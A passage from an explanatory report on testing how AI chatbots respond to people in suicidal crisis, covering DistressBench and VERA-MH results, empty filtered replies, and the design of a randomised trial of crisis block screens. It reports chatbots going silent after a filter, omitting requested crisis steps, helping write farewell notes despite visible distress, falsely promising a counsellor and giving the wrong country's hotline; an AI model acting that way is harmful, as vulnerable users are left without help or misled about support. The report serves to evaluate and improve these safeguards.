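Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action in 35.3 per cent of conversations. In a sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5 per cent, though often only a general suggestion where the clinician had asked for a particular service or safety step. Scores varied little with urgency and were lowest for self-harm without suicidal intent.

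The researchers also showed models their own replies next to replies that met a criterion the models had missed. Most of the time, a model could identify the reply that met the criterion once it had read the criterion, but didn't choose that reply as the better message. This pattern accounted for 85 per cent of the lost weight in the experiment. A company that only asks an AI judge "Which reply is better?" may therefore get approval for omissions its clinicians want to catch, so the judge also needs the clinicians' criteria.

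### A hard block in the data

*DistressBench* found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5 per cent of attempts, and the data marked these replies as filtered. The rate was 34.2 per cent in conversations where the user was growing more agitated and 0.8 per cent in those where the user was planning suicide.

The researchers accessed the model through a gateway and couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the gateway, so people using Claude's own app may never encounter it. But 46 conversations got an empty response in all three attempts, so the cause was not a temporary network fault.

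An empty reply was followed by another in 79 of 93 cases. The testing software left the blank message in the conversation history, which probably made the runs of empty replies longer, but most of these runs began at the first reply.

A company should report how often a product goes silent separately from how good its replies are, because an overall score combines the two. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6 per cent overall and went silent in only 1.7 per cent of attempts. Fable 5 scored 69.4 per cent overall but did slightly better on the conversations that both versions answered.

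### What the score leaves uncertain

Longer replies have more room to meet criteria. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment is probably too harsh, since a crisis number and a safety plan add words. Still, 747 words take about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If a criterion only requires the crisis number to be present, a reply gets the same credit whether the number is in the first line or the last.

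It is also unclear whether a higher score means better care. Of the replies the clinicians marked, those they said they would send met 66.5 per cent of the criteria, and those they wouldn't send met 58.2 per cent. The gap is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send (0.05 on the same scale as before).

The conversations are in English and assume American crisis services. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so they can't respond to the chatbot's questions, and three messages are too few to repeat Nepal and colleagues' audit of declined referrals. The test counts only the last reply, so it can also miss help offered earlier. In 21 per cent of the sampled conversations with several messages, a route to help appeared earlier but not in the final reply.

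### VERA-MH and its simulated users

A second test simulates a user who can respond. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) has an AI model play 100 invented people: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Most of the researchers work for Spring Health, a mental health company.

Early simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers told later simulated users to leave once they expected no more useful help, and many left in apparent frustration. This makes the test better suited to evaluating blocked responses, since a person giving up is one outcome a company should worry about.

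An AI judge then answers up to 35 mostly yes-or-no questions, starting with the most serious faults. The first fault it finds in an area sets that area's rating. This lets the company see what to fix, but a second fault may stay hidden.

| | *DistressBench* | VERA-MH |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Fixed messages from clinicians | An AI model playing one of 100 people |
| Length | Usually one or three user messages | Up to 30 turns |
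| Criteria | A separate weighted list for each conversation | One set of questions for every conversation |
| What the judge reads | The last reply, with the rest as context | The whole conversation |
| People not at risk | No separate control group | 10 of the 100 |
| Result | A percentage, with scores in seven areas | Ratings from "best practice" to "high potential for harm" in five areas |

Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested an earlier version with ten simulated users in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Clinicians from Spring Health rated 90 conversations, and their agreement with one another was 0.77 on a similar scale. The AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users seemed, so there is stronger evidence that the judge rates conversations as clinicians do than that the conversations are realistic.

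The two tests gave consistent results. *DistressBench* cites a study that ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the person to human care.

For a company working on its block screens, VERA-MH is better for testing what happens over a conversation, while the Scale AI benchmark is better for checking whether a particular reply contains what a clinician would want. A chatbot also loses points on VERA-MH for raising the alarm with someone who isn't at risk. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's model at around $220, so there is little reason to use only one of the two tests.

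### What a transcript can't show

Like the tests described earlier, both of these use the model through an API, without the app's own banners. Belli and colleagues state that they ignore pop-ups and any human help arranged outside the conversation. These tests might therefore give credit for a false promise of a counsellor, as training might.

Cut-off answers are a particular problem because a judge can still give them marks for compassion. If the sympathetic reply from the earlier example stops at "I want to", its score wouldn't show that it broke off mid-sentence or that the app then deleted it.

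Transluce partly closed this gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how their APIs differ from their consumer apps. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the companies also scanned a week of users' chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves, to make the simulated users more realistic. Most of the models Transluce tested were too willing to help with farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. A test of blocks should include such requests, because a filter that checks only for suicide methods may let them through.

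### A test of the whole product

In a better test, testers would use the app as a person does, on a phone or in a browser, and make an answer stop at each of the four points: the two filters, the model's own refusal and the limits on an account or its use. The company could build a test version of the app with a switch that triggers a chosen block at a chosen moment, so testers would not need to write dangerous requests.

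Using the switch doesn't test whether the filter would have acted at all. Testers should also run conversations written by clinicians through the ordinary app, along with messages from people who aren't in danger, such as a nurse or a novelist. OpenAI makes the related point that existing evaluations have focused mainly on emergencies.

| What testers check | How they record it | What counts as a failure |
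|---|---|---|
| What appears | Video of the screen for two minutes | A blank bubble, an unexplained error or a broken-off sentence |
| How fast help appears | Seconds from the block until a crisis number is readable without scrolling | More than five seconds |
| Whether the number is right for the place | Comparison with a list that crisis services have confirmed | Another country's number, a dead line or a service that is closed |
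| Whether the message is true | Comparison with the app's record of transfers and alerts | A promise of human contact that the record doesn't support |
| Whether the chat can continue | Two follow-ups, such as "please, I'm scared" and "this was for a novel" | No reply, or a reply that ignores what the person disclosed |

The five-second limit is a judgement, and people who have been suicidal should help set it. The quick-reading check proposed for the fixed screen would also suit the other screens.

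Testers should try more than one location. Shen and colleagues told their models to answer in the context of Australia, and nearly all of them still mentioned American institutions or services, in some cases an American suicide hotline. The tests should include a traveller whose phone is registered in one country and used in another. Testers should confirm phone numbers with the services and avoid repeated calls, because each test call occupies a counsellor.

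Testing four kinds of block in ten countries, on three devices and with both adult and teenage accounts, would involve 240 combinations. Each should be run repeatedly because a safety message can appear inconsistently, as ChatGPT Health's banner did. Twenty runs of each would make 4,800 runs, or 160 hours of machine time at two minutes a run. Twenty runs of one combination without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, so a company should run many more on its most common settings.

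The company shouldn't average the results into a single score, because kind wording can't make up for a phone number that doesn't work. Falsely promising a counsellor should fail the product outright, however rarely it happens.

### A randomised trial of block screens

A screen can pass every one of these checks and still lead nobody to help. To find out, a company could run the trial of crisis messages suggested earlier, with Koko's as a precedent. It could compare three screens:

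- a fixed message with a local crisis number
- the same number within a supportive reply that says what the chatbot won't do, asks what makes it hard to get in touch and keeps the chat open
- the same number with a button that connects the person to a counsellor.

The software would assign each person to one group and keep them there, because researchers could learn little about any one screen from someone who saw all three in a week.

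The main outcome would be whether the person reached a crisis counsellor within 24 hours, as confirmed by the crisis service. About ten minutes after the block, the app would ask, "How distressed do you feel right now, from 0 to 10?" The next day it would ask whether the person had talked to anyone, including family. Zuromski and colleagues note that studies have successfully used brief surveys several times a day with teenagers at high risk, so two questions are probably not too many.

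Researchers should also record who returns to the chat, but they shouldn't treat a return as a success or a failure. A person may come back because the reply was kind or because the crisis line didn't answer. Someone who stays away may be with a friend or may have given up.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 5 per cent of people who see the fixed message reach a counsellor, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 6 per cent. The number needed in each group is

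n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two contact rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance (its power) of finding a real rise of that size. With rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001, or about 8,150 people per group.

| Contact with the fixed message | Contact with the new screen | People needed per group |
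|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 42,600 |
| 0.625% | 0.75% | 68,500 |

The last row shows the effect of false alarms. The assumed rise among people at risk is still from 5 to 6 per cent, but only one in eight of the people who see the screen is at risk, and none of the others contacts anyone. The trial then needs more than eight times as many people. A company could avoid most of this increase by enrolling only people whose messages its filter scores as high-risk, but it would learn less about people who only hint that they are at risk.

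Testing both new screens against the fixed message increases the number of people needed per group from 8,150 to about 9,900, because making two comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. The three groups would need nearly 30,000 people in total. More than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal thinking, so even if only one in a hundred had agreed to take part and then had a response blocked, the trial would have enough participants in about three weeks.

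The question about distress needs far fewer people. About 390 answers per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

### Why taps on a link mislead

A company can count taps on a crisis link within minutes and without asking anyone's permission, so it will be tempted to use them as the main outcome. Suppose it shows 1,000 people a phone number in plain text with a small link, and another 1,000 people a large button.

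| | Number with a small link | Large button |
|---|---|---|
| Tapped | 100 | 180 |
| Tapped and reached a counsellor | 40 | 45 |
| Dialled the number themselves and reached a counsellor | 20 | 5 |
| Reached a counsellor in all | 60 | 50 |

The button got far more taps, but more people reached a counsellor through the plain number. Some people tap by accident or out of curiosity, and others hang up while they wait. Some copy the number onto another phone, perhaps because a parent can see the first one. Taps are useful for finding a broken link, and taps that don't lead to a conversation may indicate a long queue.

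Testers would need a crisis service's help to count contacts. Each group's link could carry a random code that works once, and each group's screen could show a different phone number that forwards to the same line. The service would send back only the totals for each group. The extra forwarding numbers could fail, so testers would have to check them every day.

### Consent, privacy and when to stop

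The advance request for consent should be short and separate from the company's terms of service. It should explain that the person may see one of several crisis messages, that every version includes a working number, and that they can leave the trial at any time. An ethics committee outside the company should approve the wording. People who agree may trust the company more than those who decline, so the results may not apply to the most wary users.

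The first trial should include only adults. Zuromski and colleagues want young people who have lived through such crises to help design research on chatbots, and a later trial for teenagers should start by involving them in its design. Whether to require a parent's permission would be a difficult choice, because requiring it for every teenager would exclude many of those who are unsafe at home.

The trial's records would amount to a list of people whom a chatbot had flagged as suicidal. The company should keep only a random identifier, the trial group, the time and the answers, with no text from the chat, and delete the file on a date it announces beforehand. It should also promise not to use the records for advertising or for closing accounts. The company and the crisis service don't need to share chats or counselling conversations with each other.

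Someone who writes that they are acting on suicidal thoughts should be kept out of the trial and given the fullest response the company has. This leaves out some of the people the researchers most want to help, but assigning them a screen at random would be hard to defend.

An independent board should have the power to stop the trial without the company's agreement. It should include a statistician, specialists in suicide prevention and someone who has been suicidal. If a phone number stops working, users are told someone is coming when no one is, or the chat fails after a block, the board should stop the trial for that group the same day. It should pause recruitment if the trial lengthens the queue at the crisis line.

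The board would also compare the groups when a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the people had taken part. If these three comparisons and the final one each used the ordinary 5 per cent threshold, the overall chance of a false positive would rise to about 13 per cent. The board should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop the trial early because a screen seems to work, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. It should require less evidence to stop a screen that seems to leave people more distressed or less likely to reach help.

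Suicide attempts and deaths would probably be too few to compare between groups. The board should still review each one it learns of, including exactly what was on the screen, because one recording can show a fault that doesn't appear in the averages.
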